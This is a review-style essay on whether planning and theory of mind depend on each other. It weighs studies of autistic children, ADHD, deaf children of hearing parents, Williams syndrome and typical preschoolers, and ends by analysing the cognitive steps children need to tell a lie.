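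White's account explains tower puzzles less easily than card sorting, because in a tower puzzle the participant can see the goal and the tester states the rules. Robinson and colleagues found that autistic children needed more moves on the Tower of London and broke the rules more often. The children may not have realised that the tester wanted them to think before moving, which could explain the extra moves but not why they broke rules they had just heard.

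Researchers could test the proposal by giving the same tower problems with the usual instructions and with fuller ones. The fuller instructions would tell participants to work out the whole sequence before touching a disc, and explain that they lose points for every extra move. If White is right, autistic people should do about as well as others with the fuller instructions, and those with the poorest theory of mind should improve most. If autistic people have trouble with planning itself, the gap should remain, and it should grow as the problems get longer. Comparing the two versions of the Zoo Map test wouldn't settle this, because the second version gives participants a plan as well as clearer instructions.

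### More recent tests of planning

Hill (2004) listed studies that tested planning in autistic people with the Tower of Hanoi, mazes and other tasks. Every study found a significant difference from a well-matched comparison group. But when Happé and colleagues used a computerised version of the Tower of London, autistic children without intellectual disability performed normally.

Intelligence may account for some of the disagreement. Panerai, Tasca and colleagues (2014), in *Executive Functions and Adaptive Behaviour in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, tested 27 autistic children. Eleven had average intelligence, eight were borderline and eight had a mild intellectual disability. All three groups did worse on the Tower of London than non-autistic children with similar nonverbal ability, so low intelligence probably wasn't the only cause. But the groups were very small, and the matching was least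 reliable for the children with intellectual disability.

In the same study, parents of autistic children with average intelligence reported more trouble with planning and organisation at home than parents of typically developing children did. This is some evidence against White's view, because the problem wasn't confined to tests. But parents have unspoken expectations too, and a child might misunderstand those.

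*Prospective memory and executive functions in adults across the wider autistic spectrum* (Nürnberg and Altgassen, 2026) found no significant difference on the Tower of Hanoi between 30 autistic adults and 30 non-autistic adults of similar age and nonverbal ability. The study included people with a wide range of cognitive ability. On the three-disc puzzle, which requires at least seven moves, the autistic adults averaged 11.3 moves and the non-autistic adults 10.9. On the four-disc puzzle, which requires at least 15, the averages were 29.7 and 25.9.

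These averages cover only people who finished the puzzle. With three discs, 24 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults finished. With four, 15 and 21 did, so that comparison leaves out half of the autistic group and 30% of the non-autistic group. People who can't plan well are less likely to finish, so leaving them out could hide a real difference. The remaining groups were also small. If autistic adults were half a standard deviation worse, a comparison of 15 people with 21 would detect this only about three times in ten.

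Nürnberg and Altgassen urge caution for similar reasons and recommend the Tower of London for future studies because its difficulty can increase in smaller steps. Their result shows that some autistic adults can solve the Tower of Hanoi about as well as other people, but it is weak evidence that autistic adults in general have no trouble with planning.

The two groups did differ in remembering to carry out an intention. The experimenter asked them to put a coin in a box whenever she introduced a task with a particular sentence. The autistic adults remembered 1.7 times out of four on average, and the others remembered 3.1 times. This kind of forgetting could lower an autistic person's score on Six Elements even if they were good at working out a sequence of moves.

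### How general is the difficulty with theory of mind?

A third of the autistic children in Pellicano's study had neither impairment, and the autistic and typically developing groups' scores overlapped considerably. It would therefore be wrong to assume that an autistic person has a poor theory of mind or can't plan. However, the children who passed the theory-of-mind tests may have relied on language and general reasoning instead of thinking about minds. This suspicion was behind Happé's Strange Stories, and Pellicano's results can't rule it out.

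Researchers also disagree about what failing a false-belief test means. Romero-Munguía argues for a rival theory, that autism results from faulty memory for unconscious routines. He has collected several findings that complicate the usual interpretation. In one test, the experimenter says that Mary's kitten is in the bedroom but that Mary thinks it is in the kitchen, and then asks where Mary will look for it. Many autistic people who fail the Sally and Anne test get this right. They can use someone's false belief to predict what that person will do, even though they know where the kitten really is, so their difficulty with Sally may be in working out what she believes. Showing beliefs in thought bubbles also helps both autistic children and typically developing three-year-olds.

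Autistic children and adolescents have trouble with some questions that don't involve minds. They did worse than others with similar vocabulary on questions like "If there had been no fire, where would Peter be?" This suggests a broader difficulty in reasoning about situations that differ from reality, but their success with false photographs suggests a narrower difficulty in reasoning about minds.

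Matching groups by vocabulary may make the difficulty look more specific than it is. Autistic people's vocabulary is often better than their grammar, so a comparison group with the same vocabulary may understand complicated sentences better. This could have affected the 1985 study too.

Even the standard false-belief tests can give different results for the same child. In the Smarties test, a child finds a pencil in a sweet tube and has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think is in it. In a study of autistic children and children with moderate learning difficulties, some in each group passed either this test or the Sally and Anne test but not both. Among those with learning difficulties, 61% failed only the Sally and Anne test, compared with 19% of the autistic children. The choice of test therefore partly determines which autistic children seem to have a poor theory of mind.

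## What do other developmental conditions show?

None of the autistic children in Pellicano's study had poor executive function but normal theory of mind. Children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) seem more likely to show that combination, because a child can be very inattentive or impulsive and still understand other people. Deaf children with hearing parents might show the reverse. Many miss early conversations about what people think and want, which could hold back theory of mind without affecting planning.

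### ADHD: the first studies

In *Executive control and higher‐order theory of mind in children*, Perner, Kain and Barchfeld (2002) had nursery teachers rate 234 children aged four and a half to six and a half. By slightly lenient criteria, 21 were at risk of ADHD. These children did worse than a comparison group of the same age on several executive tasks, but no worse on advanced theory of mind tests, such as those of second-order beliefs. In the comparison group, children with better executive skills also tended to do better on the advanced tests.

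Perner and colleagues argue that better executive control therefore can't drive the later development of theory of mind. This counts against Russell if his account extends to second-order beliefs. It is less of a problem if children need executive function only to first grasp the idea of belief, because these children might have had enough executive function to do that.

Casula, Belluardo and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Role of Empathy in ADHD Children* that the at-risk children had difficulty with executive skills, including planning. If so, they resembled G.T., except that they were still acquiring both planning and theory of mind. However, the group included only 21 children, who had been rated by teachers rather than diagnosed.

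Charman, Carroll and Sturge (2001), in *Theory of mind, executive function and social competence in boys with ADHD*, compared 22 boys diagnosed with ADHD with 22 typically developing boys. The two groups did equally well on an advanced test of theory of mind, but the boys with ADHD did worse on a test of inhibition. They did no worse on a planning test after the researchers adjusted for age and IQ, though the adjustment may have hidden some difficulty with planning, since planning tests also draw on general reasoning. The study is evidence that theory of mind can be normal when inhibition is poor, but it provides little evidence about whether theory of mind can be normal when planning is poor.

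### Do children with ADHD plan badly?

Boshomane, Pillay and Meyer (2020) found the largest difference, in *Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and behavioural planning deficiencies in South African primary school children*. They screened 5,480 children using ratings from parents and teachers, then gave the Tower of London to 78 with symptoms of ADHD and 78 without. The children with symptoms averaged 46.1 moves and 117 seconds, compared with 27.3 moves and 52 seconds for the others.

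It isn't clear what the move counts cover. The test had 12 problems, each requiring two to five moves. If it included at least one problem of each length, nobody could have solved them all in fewer than 30 moves, so 27.3 can't be the average total for a completed test. It might be the average number of unnecessary moves. The difference in time is in the same direction, but the researchers matched the groups for age, sex and language, not intelligence, so some of the gap may reflect general ability.

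Inattention seems to have mattered more than impulsiveness. Children who were mainly inattentive averaged 50.0 moves, and those who were both inattentive and hyperactive averaged 47.4. Those who were mainly hyperactive and impulsive averaged 32.0, which wasn't significantly different from the comparison group, although this subgroup had only 12 children. A child whose attention wanders from the goal picture could waste many moves despite being able to work out the right sequence, so the poor results don't necessarily show a specific problem with planning.

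Other researchers found no planning problem. Boshomane and colleagues cite two studies in which Tower of London scores didn't distinguish children with ADHD from other children. In a third, by Geurts and colleagues, children with ADHD did as well as the comparison group on every planning measure, even as the problems required more planning. That study was smaller, so it could have missed a moderate difference. ADHD probably makes planning tests harder for many children, but a diagnosis alone isn't good evidence that a particular child plans badly.

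### Theory of mind in ADHD

The early reports of normal theory of mind haven't held up well for children. Bora and Pantelis (2015), in *Meta-analysis of social cognition in attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)*, combined 44 studies that compared people with ADHD to healthy people. On average, those with ADHD scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on theory of mind. If scores are normally distributed, the average person with ADHD would outscore only about a third of healthy people. The difference wasn't significant in adults, so the gap among children alone is probably larger. Autistic people had clearly greater difficulty than people with ADHD.

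Charman and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of 0.43, because a study with two groups of 22 would find it statistically significant less than 30% of the time. Their result is therefore compatible with a real, moderate problem, and so is the result from the 21 at-risk children.

The studies that Casula and colleagues review differ even on which tests children with ADHD find difficult. In one, 69 children with ADHD did worse than 69 others on both first- and second-order beliefs. In another, 42 children with ADHD had difficulty only with second-order beliefs, as we would expect from a mild problem. But in a study of 17 children, the difficulty was with the Sally and Anne test and not with the Ice Cream Van story. Anyone who can follow what John thinks Mary thinks should be able to follow what Sally thinks. The result could be due to chance or lapses of attention, or the harder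 story may have been too difficult for many children in both groups.

A medication experiment suggests that attention is part of the explanation. Maoz and colleagues found that children with ADHD did poorly on a faux pas test, but did about as well as healthy children after taking methylphenidate, a stimulant that improves attention. A drug can't quickly give a child an understanding of what people believe or why remarks hurt them. Unless practice on the test explains the improvement, the children probably already had much of this understanding but couldn't always use it.

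Some of the average deficit may also come from children with ADHD who are autistic. Charman, writing about a later study of adolescents, reports that up to 40% of autistic young people meet the criteria for ADHD, and that people with both conditions may have trouble with both theory of mind and executive function. A few such children in an ADHD group would lower its average on theory of mind even if ADHD itself had no effect. Bora and Pantelis say that general cognitive difficulties also contribute.

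Adults with ADHD are better evidence that one ability can fail without the other. *Impaired empathy but no theory of mind deficits* compared 30 adults with ADHD who had never been treated for it to 30 healthy adults. Those with ADHD had deficits in various executive functions and reported less empathy on a questionnaire, but they did just as well on a test of interpreting what film characters are thinking. *A Systematic Review on Social Cognition in ADHD* likewise found that the difficulties seen in children were absent in studies of adults.

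If the adults had executive problems throughout childhood, those problems may have delayed their theory of mind but didn't prevent it. That would be hard to reconcile with a strong version of Russell's account, in which theory of mind can't develop without normal executive function, but it would fit a weaker version in which children need only some minimum level. Nobody tested these adults as children, though, and people who reach adulthood without treatment may always have had milder difficulties.

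The adults didn't take a planning test either, though this may matter less than it seems. *The Role of Executive Functions in Social Cognition among Children*, a study of children with Down's syndrome, notes that earlier research generally linked false-belief understanding to flexibility, inhibition and working memory, but not to planning. We should therefore be less surprised to find good theory of mind alongside poor planning than alongside poor inhibition. But the evidence that ADHD is an example of good theory of mind with poor planning still comes mainly from the 21 children from the nurseries.

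### Deaf children with hearing parents

Most deaf children have hearing parents, who usually can't sign fluently when the child is born. These children often pass false-belief tests years later than hearing children. Deaf children whose parents are deaf, and who learn to sign from birth, pass at about the usual age, so deafness itself can't be the cause of the delay. The more likely cause is that children who learn a language late have fewer conversations, and so fewer chances to hear people explain what they think and why they were mistaken.

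Language also affects how well children understand the tests, so in 2002 Tyron Woolfe, Stephen Want and Michael Siegal used pictures of people's thoughts to reduce this effect. Deaf children who had learned to sign late still did worse than those who had signed from birth, even after the researchers accounted for grammar, spatial ability and executive function. Weak executive function therefore doesn't seem to explain the late signers' delay in theory of mind.

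That doesn't show that executive function was normal. In a 2017 study, Nicola Botting and colleagues tested 108 deaf and 125 hearing children on a range of executive function tasks that didn't require speech. The deaf children did worse, even after adjustment for nonverbal intelligence, and their weaker language statistically accounted for much of the gap. Limited access to language may therefore hold back both theory of mind and executive function.

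Children who learned to sign late would be a useful comparison for Perner's account, because many of them fail the Sally and Anne test, which B.M. passed. If several of them failed it but solved difficult tower problems, that would show that people can learn to plan without first being able to reason about false beliefs. The group averages don't show this. They suggest that conversation affects theory of mind more directly than executive function does, but not that planning is unaffected.

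### Williams syndrome and the parts of theory of mind

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition that usually involves intellectual disability and particular difficulty with spatial tasks. People with it tend to be very sociable and interested in faces, and psychologists once thought that their theory of mind might be intact. Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan tested this in 2000 by comparing children who had the syndrome with children who had other intellectual disabilities but similar language and IQ. The children with Williams syndrome did no better on false-belief tests or at explaining why people act as they do.

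Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan concluded that theory of mind has a perceptual component, which involves picking up what people feel or intend from their faces and voices, and a cognitive component, which involves reasoning about what people believe. In their view, Williams syndrome spares only the perceptual component. The evidence that this component is spared is weaker than the evidence that the cognitive one is impaired, because the children, though drawn to people, also did no better than the others at recognising emotional expressions.

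Joseph and Tager-Flusberg (2004) tested theory of mind and executive control, including planning, in 31 autistic children who could speak. The scores helped explain the severity of the children's communication problems, even after allowing for language ability, but they didn't explain the severity of their difficulties with back-and-forth social interaction. Those difficulties may depend more on quick responses to other people than on reasoning about their beliefs.

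Williams syndrome can't easily show whether planning is separate from theory of mind. The condition impairs spatial ability, and planning tests such as tower puzzles and route maps are spatial, so a person with it might fail them for reasons unrelated to planning. Williams syndrome is still relevant because it shows that "good theory of mind" can refer to different skills. A claim that someone has theory of mind but can't plan should specify which of those skills they have.

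### Are these children missing a part?

Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist who studied Williams syndrome, objected to treating developmental conditions like adult brain damage. G.T. had a mature brain before her stroke, so we can reasonably assume that the undamaged parts kept working much as before. In a child with a genetic condition, the brain develops atypically from the start. A small early difference can change what the child pays attention to, which changes what they learn and how their brain develops. Even abilities that look unaffected may have developed differently.

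Her best-known example is face recognition. People with Williams syndrome can score in the normal range on standard tests, but they seem to rely more on individual features, such as the shape of the nose, and less on how the features are arranged. Their normal scores therefore don't show that a normal face-recognition system is intact. Similarly, a child might pass a false-belief test by using a verbal rule that most children don't need.

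One reply is that someone who can reliably work out what other people believe in unfamiliar situations has theory of mind, however they do it. Researchers can check for shortcuts by changing the task so that a simple rule gives the wrong answer. The objection is stronger against using an atypical child to infer how a typical mind is organised, because the child may have built the two abilities from different components.

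It therefore weakens the argument from Williams syndrome most, because that argument divides typical theory of mind into two components based on an uneven set of skills in people whose condition affects the brain from the start. The result for adults with ADHD is less vulnerable, since it would be hard to follow the characters in a film using one memorised rule. But the systematic review suggests that people with ADHD may learn other ways to cope with social situations, so their normal scores don't show that their theory of mind works in the usual way.

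Charman and colleagues found a possible sign of such a difference. Parents' ratings of social competence were related to theory of mind and executive function in the typically developing boys, but not in the boys with ADHD. With only 22 boys in a group, though, a correlation has to be at least about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so the contrast may be due to chance. The objection applies less to the results from the at-risk children, who had relatively mild symptoms and attended ordinary nurseries.

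Deaf children's delay in theory of mind seems to come from their surroundings rather than from an atypical brain, but years without full access to language could still alter how their other abilities develop. This might lower their scores on executive tests, as Botting and colleagues' results suggest, and normal scores might reflect extra reliance on visual skills.

However, an unusual route can still be evidence about what acquiring theory of mind requires. If a child with very poor executive function acquires it this way, normal executive function isn't strictly necessary, even if most children depend on it.

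## Does one ability come first in typical development?

Children with developmental conditions can show that an unusual route to theory of mind exists, but not which route most children take. Psychologists therefore also test typically developing children between about three and six, who are starting to pass false-belief tasks and getting much better at controlling their actions. Most of this research measures inhibition, working memory or rule-switching. Few researchers have measured planning separately, so a small study that did is worth examining closely.

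### Planning and inhibition in the same children

Carlson, Moses and Claxton (2004), in *Individual differences in executive functioning and theory of mind*, tested 49 three- and four-year-olds. They measured theory of mind with a false-belief task and an appearance-reality task. In an appearance-reality task, a child usually handles a sponge that looks like a rock, then says what it looks like and what it really is.

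The three planning tasks were the Tower of Hanoi, Truck Loading and Kitten Delivery. In Truck Loading, the child delivers coloured party invitations to houses of matching colours, and has to load the truck in reverse order so that each invitation is on top when it is needed. Children also did three inhibition tasks. In Bear/Dragon, the child follows a bear's instructions but ignores a dragon's. In Whisper, the child whispers the names of cartoon characters instead of calling them out. In Gift Delay, the child must not peek while the tester wraps a present.

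Children who did better on Bear/Dragon and Whisper also did better on theory of mind, even after adjustment for age, vocabulary and planning. Once the other measures were included, planning scores didn't detectably improve the prediction of theory of mind. Good planners may still have done better at theory of mind than poor planners, both because older children tend to do better on all of these tasks and because Truck Loading itself requires some inhibition. The child has to resist loading the first house's invitation first.

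A real link could have gone undetected, because unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of two tests, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

If the true correlation between planning and theory of mind is 0.4, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the expected correlation between the scores is only 0.25. A study of 49 children would then have about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant correlation, even before adjusting for other variables.

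Planning tasks for young children may well be this unreliable. Osterhaus, Sodian and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Relations Among Theory of Mind, Advanced Theory of Mind*, gave Truck Loading to four-year-olds, with two attempts at each level of difficulty. On average, the children scored between the two-house and three-house levels. Two invitations can be loaded in only two orders, so a child who loads them at random will be right half the time. Scorers agreed almost perfectly about what each child had done, but their agreement doesn't show whether the child would do the same a week later.

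Inhibition tasks are noisy too, yet two of them still predicted theory of mind. So the 2004 result is some evidence that inhibition matters more than planning at this age, but only weak evidence that planning doesn't matter at all.

### The link with executive function as a whole

The evidence about inhibition is much stronger. Carlson and Moses (2001), in *Individual Differences in Inhibitory Control and Children's Theory of Mind*, gave 107 three- and four-year-olds several tests of inhibition and theory of mind and found a correlation of 0.66 between the two. Age explains part of this correlation, but a link remained after they adjusted for age, verbal ability, family size and several other factors.

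They also distinguished tests in which children must act against their first impulse, such as Bear/Dragon, from tests in which they only have to wait. Scores on both kinds were related to theory of mind, but only scores on the conflict tests still predicted it after adjustment for the other kind. This fits the later finding that Gift Delay didn't predict theory of mind. Being able to wait seems to matter less than being able to give one response while another is tempting.

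*Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* (Devine and Hughes, 2014) combined 102 studies of nearly 10,000 children aged three to six and found an average correlation of 0.38 between executive function and false-belief understanding. The earlier meta-analysis that Perner and colleagues cite found a stronger relationship, with an effect size of 1.08, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48. A correlation of 0.38 means that the two sets of scores share only about 15% of their variation, and this falls to about 8% after adjustment for verbal ability.

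Some of the studies tested the same children more than once, which gives better evidence about which ability comes first. Early executive function predicted later false-belief understanding, even after researchers adjusted for the children's earlier theory of mind and verbal ability, but early false-belief understanding didn't predict later executive function. We would expect this asymmetry if Russell were right that theory of mind needs executive function, whereas Perner's account predicts the opposite.

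But the asymmetry could partly come from the tests. Most three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks, so their scores vary too little to predict much, while their executive scores vary more. Some researchers have also found that early theory of mind, or the skills that lead up to it, predicts later executive function. The evidence favours Russell's direction over Perner's, but it doesn't rule out some influence both ways.

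### Forming the concept or passing the test

If early executive function does contribute to later false-belief scores, it could do so in two ways, based on Louis Moses's distinction between acquiring a concept and using it. On the emergence account, children need executive function to form the concept of belief, because a child who can't set aside their own view may never notice that other people see things differently. On the expression account, they need it only to show on a test what they already understand.

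Only the emergence account says that executive function has to come first. If the expression account is right, a child could understand belief before having much self-control, but psychologists would not see that understanding until later.

Devine, White and colleagues (2016), in *Theory of Mind in Middle Childhood*, argue that the expression account predicts links between scores at the same age but not between early executive function and later theory of mind. If so, the asymmetry in the meta-analysis should favour the emergence account. This inference seems premature, because children with good self-control at three tend to have good self-control at five. They could therefore do better on a demanding theory-of-mind test at five without having needed self-control to form the concept it tests. To rule this out, researchers would also have to adjust for executive function at the later age.

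A more direct approach is to reduce the demands of the false-belief task. If three-year-olds then pass, they probably understood belief all along. Osterhaus and Sodian's team cite several results of this kind, including some toddlers who passed less demanding tasks before their third birthday. In another study, four-year-olds' executive function was related to performance on a standard false-belief task but not on an easier version, as the expression account predicts.

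Perner and colleagues found the opposite with their explanation task, which correlated with card sorting as strongly as the ordinary task did. They based it on an experiment by Elizabeth Robinson and Peter Mitchell about identical twins. Both twins put a ball in a box, and one leaves. The other moves the ball to a second box. When they come back, one twin goes to the wrong box, and the child chooses between two explanations: that twin had left the room early, or he had stayed and played with the ball. In one of Robinson and Mitchell's experiments, 67% of children chose the right explanation, but only 15% could predict where a mistaken character would look.

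Perner and colleagues point out that guessing accounts for much of this gap. Children who don't understand belief will pick the right explanation half the time, whereas on the prediction task they nearly always choose the object's real location. They calculate that only 24.5% of the children understood the explanation task, which is not much more than 15%. But their calculation subtracts the correct guesses that 85% of the children would make, and if more than 15% understood, fewer than 85% were guessing. If $u$ is the proportion who understood, then

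$$u + \frac{1-u}{2} = 0.67$$

and $u$ is 0.34. The gap is therefore 19 percentage points, twice what they estimate. Guessing explains a lot of the apparent early understanding, but there may be some left over.

Experiments with infants make even fewer demands, because the researchers only measure where the infants look and for how long. Some psychologists have concluded from these experiments that children understand false beliefs in their second year. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, point out that many laboratories have failed to replicate the findings, and that an infant who expects people to look for an object where they last saw it may be following a rule about behaviour rather than thinking about beliefs. Devine and Hughes found that executive function was less closely linked to these indirect measures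 than to ordinary false-belief tasks. This result would support the expression account if the infants were reasoning about beliefs, but we would also expect it if they weren't.

Brain scans provide some evidence against the expression account. Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues found that three- and four-year-olds' success on false-belief tasks was associated with how mature the connections were in regions that adults use to think about minds, independently of the children's executive function. If the children had failed only because the tasks demanded too much control, we would expect their success to depend on regions involved in executive function. The finding doesn't give the emergence account much support either, because that account also expects executive function to matter.

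### Why good self-control isn't enough

*The Development of Executive Functioning and Theory of Mind* (Sabbagh et al., 2006) compared 109 preschoolers in Beijing with 107 in the United States. The Chinese children did better on every measure of executive function but no better on theory of mind. Within each country, children with better executive function tended to have better theory of mind.

This result is surprising on the simplest version of the expression account. If American three-year-olds understood belief and lacked only the self-control to show it, the children in Beijing should have passed earlier. The result also shows that executive function is not sufficient for theory of mind. It could still be necessary, if children also need something else that the children in Beijing had no more of than the American children.

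One possible explanation is experience. Benson (2014) set out to test whether executive skills help children learn about belief from their experiences. On this view, a child with good self-control still needs conversation about mental states, which deaf children who learn to sign late often miss. Jill and Peter de Villiers mention a suggestion that Chinese parents talk to their children relatively little about mental states. If so, having less of this talk might roughly offset the children's stronger executive function. Nobody measured the talk in the Beijing comparison, so this is only a possibility.

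In a training experiment published in 2013, Benson and colleagues taught children about other people's mental states, and those with better executive function at the start improved more on false-belief tests. This is better evidence for the emergence account than a simple correlation, because all the children received relevant experience and some were apparently better able to learn from it. But executive function might also have helped them show what they had learned. A low-demand test after the training would help separate these explanations, because if the children with better executive function still did better, they had probably learned more.

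Language is another candidate, and de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) studied it together with inhibition. They tested 258 children aged three to five, from under-resourced communities, over several months. They were particularly interested in sentences like "Miriam thought that she baked the bread", which can be true even when the part after "thought that", called the complement, is false. To test whether children understand complements, a tester might tell them that a woman said she had found her slipper, but it was really a mouse, and then ask what the woman *said* she found. Three-year-olds usually answer "mouse".

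At the first test, inhibition, vocabulary and understanding of complements were all linked to false-belief reasoning. By the last test, understanding complements was the main direct influence, while inhibition and vocabulary contributed mostly through their earlier effects. De Villiers and de Villiers conclude that children need a certain amount of executive function and vocabulary before complements can help them. This is a kind of emergence account, but it gives inhibition a limited and mostly early role.

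The complement test looks a lot like a false-belief task, since the child has to report something untrue while knowing the truth. Some researchers have tried versions that don't tell the child the truth. Scores on such a test were unrelated to false-belief reasoning in a Dutch study but still closely related to it in an English one, so it isn't clear how much of the effect is due to grammar.

The broader claim that language matters has more support. Li and Leung (2024), in *The roles of language and executive function*, tested 160 Mandarin-speaking children and found that language predicted both first- and second-order false-belief reasoning when they adjusted for age and executive function.

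### Older children and adults

The link between executive function and theory of mind seems to change after the preschool years. Devine and colleagues followed 137 children from about age six to age ten. The two abilities were related at both ages, but neither at six predicted the other at ten. Most children have a basic concept of belief by six, so executive function may then help them use it rather than acquire it.

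Among adults, even the correlation may be small. In *On the (lack of) association between theory of mind and executive functions*, Di Tella, Ardito and colleagues (2020) tested 81 healthy adults aged 19 to 27, nearly all students. They used eight Strange Stories about mental states, eight about physical events, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test and four executive tests, and concluded that theory of mind and executive function weren't associated.

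Scores on a task-switching test correlated at about 0.26 with scores on the mental-state stories (p = 0.021). This would usually count as statistically significant, but it missed the stricter cut-off of 0.017 that Di Tella and colleagues used because they were making several comparisons. Fluid intelligence was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.39, and task-switching added nothing once they had taken fluid intelligence into account.

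One of their executive tests was the Tower of London, which they classed as a measure of inhibition, so their conclusions don't mention planning. But this is one of the few studies that gave healthy adults both a tower puzzle and the Strange Stories. Tower scores correlated significantly with scores on the physical stories (0.27) but not on the mental-state stories (0.19). These correlations are too close to suggest that planning is more strongly related to understanding objects than to understanding minds. With 81 people, the true correlation for the mental-state stories could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.4.

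Little or no link in adults would fit the view that executive function matters mostly while children are forming the concept of belief. But healthy students may have more than enough executive function for these stories, which would hide any dependence on it.

### Wade's review of the three accounts

In 2018, Mark Wade and colleagues reviewed the evidence from brain development, patients and imaging to see which of the three accounts (Russell's, Perner's or a shared resource) it supports. They were confident in ruling out only the strict version of the shared-resource account, in which theory of mind and executive function depend on exactly the same brain structures. They think the two abilities probably have separate mechanisms but also share some general-purpose ones. They also think it unlikely that either ability is enough to produce the other.

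They find that most behavioural studies suggest that executive function influences theory of mind, but they suspect this is partly because researchers have seldom looked for an influence in the other direction. The brain evidence points slightly the other way. A network that adults use when thinking about minds looks nearly adult-like by age two, before the networks for executive control have developed as far. This is a weak argument for Perner's account, though, because nobody measured the infants' abilities, and a network can be in place years before a child can use it to work out what Sally thinks.

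Wade and colleagues deliberately excluded planning, organisation and strategy formation from their definition of executive function. They also excluded deception and lying from theory of mind. Their conclusion is therefore about how understanding beliefs, desires and emotions relates mainly to inhibition, working memory and flexibility. It can't establish whether planning and theory of mind develop in a fixed order.

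### Has anyone tested the order for planning?

The 2026 study by Osterhaus and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. They followed 203 German children from age four, retesting 180 at five and a half and 158 at seven and a half. At four, the children took a working memory test, an inhibition test and Truck Loading, and the researchers combined the results into one executive score. At seven and a half, the theory-of-mind tests were harder and included a double bluff and a story about what a coach thinks a boy knows about the coach's wishes.

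Executive function at age four predicted theory of mind at seven and a half, but not at five and a half. Executive function at five and a half didn't predict theory of mind two years later. A model in which theory of mind influenced executive function, rather than the reverse, fitted the data clearly worse.

Osterhaus and colleagues suggest that executive function helps most when children are about to make a conceptual leap, such as from understanding first-order beliefs to understanding beliefs about beliefs. The tests at five and a half may instead have measured theory of mind poorly. By then, 88% of the children counted as competent at theory of mind, up from 23% at four, so there was little variation left to predict. Theory of mind at five and a half also didn't predict theory of mind at seven and a half, which would be odd if both sets of tests measured the ability well.

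Only the executive score at age four included a planning test, and only that score predicted later theory of mind. Planning might be the reason, but so might inhibition, working memory or the problems with the middle set of tests, and the researchers didn't analyse planning separately. A simple first step would be to count how many four-year-olds in a study like this passed the false-belief tasks but couldn't load the truck for even two houses, and how many could load the truck but failed the false-belief tasks. If both groups were sizeable and the same children showed the same pattern when retested, neither ability would have to come first, at least at that basic level.

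The best-supported claim about inhibition is that preschoolers who are better at it tend to do better on false-belief tasks. There is also fairly good evidence that early executive function, often measured partly by inhibition, predicts later theory of mind more consistently than early theory of mind predicts later executive function. It has not been proven that children need good inhibition before they can form the concept of belief.

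Carlson, Moses and Claxton analysed planning separately, as Pellicano did with autistic children, but neither study followed the children over time. So neither could show whether early planning by itself predicts later theory of mind, or early theory of mind predicts later planning.

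## Which of the two does deception need?

People can use theory of mind without misleading anyone, as when a teacher works out why a pupil is confused or a friend guesses what would be comforting to hear. Understanding beliefs also isn't enough to make someone a good liar, because a liar has to keep quiet about the truth, tell a plausible lie, and remember it afterwards.

### The steps of a lie

*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines lying as saying something you believe is untrue, intending someone else to believe it. By that definition every lie requires some theory of mind, because nobody can intend to create a belief without some idea of what a belief is. But a person can say the same words without that intention. A small child may have learned that "no" prevents a scolding, and deny breaking a vase without considering what her mother will think.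 Experimenters who hear the denial have to guess whether the child meant to create a false belief.

Anna, in Happé's story, breaks a vase and tells her mother that the dog did it. Her lie has up to four steps.

| Step | What Anna has to do | Abilities it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Represent what the other person knows | realise that her mother didn't see the vase break | theory of mind |
| Hold back the truth | not blurt out "I did it" | inhibition |
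| Produce a false signal | blame the dog, who could plausibly have done it | theory of mind, unless a stock denial will do |
| Keep the story consistent | remember later that the dog was supposedly in the room | working memory and theory of mind |

Goushiki, in *Understanding Mental-State and Executive Function in Deception*, likewise treats executive function and understanding mental states as separate requirements. But the executive functions Anna needs are mainly inhibition and working memory. She hardly has to plan, because the deception may be over in seconds.

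Suppose a man loses his job and pretends to his wife for six months that he still has it. He would have to leave the house every morning, replace his salary before she sees a bank statement, and stop former colleagues from phoning. These steps have to happen in the right order, so he needs planning. He also needs theory of mind repeatedly, to keep track of who knows what and to notice when his wife becomes suspicious.

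### Experiments that separate the steps

A child can keep a thief away from a sweet by locking the box it's in or by saying the box is locked. Both require understanding what the thief wants, but only the lie works by changing what the thief believes. In 1992, Beate Sodian and Uta Frith compared sabotage and deception in autistic children, children with intellectual disabilities and typically developing children. The autistic children were good at sabotaging a rival, but generally worse than typically developing children at lying or pointing to the wrong place. Most autistic children with the verbal ability of a four- or five-year-old failed the deception task, which most typically developing four-year-olds passed. Bagnall, Russell and colleagues (2021) review this experiment and 27 other studies in *Deceptive behaviour in autism*.

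Sodian and Frith concluded that poor theory of mind was the main obstacle to deception. The children's success at sabotage suggested that they understood the game and could control their behaviour. Once the analysis included false-belief scores, neither diagnosis nor verbal ability predicted who could deceive.

However, sabotage may require less self-control than deception. Nothing tempts a child to leave the box unlocked, but when someone asks where the sweet is, the child is strongly tempted to point at it. Perner and colleagues describe an experiment by Stephanie Carlson and others in which children deceived more easily by turning a mechanical pointer towards an empty location than by pointing with a finger or answering aloud. The false message is the same in each case, so a poor understanding of belief can't easily explain the difference. Habit might explain it, because people are used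 to pointing at things with their fingers but not with mechanical pointers.

James Russell and colleagues had already found signs of this problem in 1991 with the windows task. The child can see through windows which of two boxes contains a chocolate, but the opponent can't. To win the chocolate, the child has to point to the empty box. Most three-year-olds pointed to the box with the chocolate on every trial, according to *Strategic game playing in children through the windows task* (Samuels, 1996). Autistic participants also kept pointing to the chocolate, more than typically developing four-year-olds or children with intellectual disabilities did.

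In 1993, Claire Hughes and Russell removed the opponent from the windows task, leaving nobody to deceive. The autistic participants did no better, so trouble with another person's beliefs can't fully explain the original failure. Hill therefore lists the task as a test of inhibition. But the result doesn't show that the participants' theory of mind was normal, because someone who has trouble with both theory of mind and inhibition would fail with or without an opponent.

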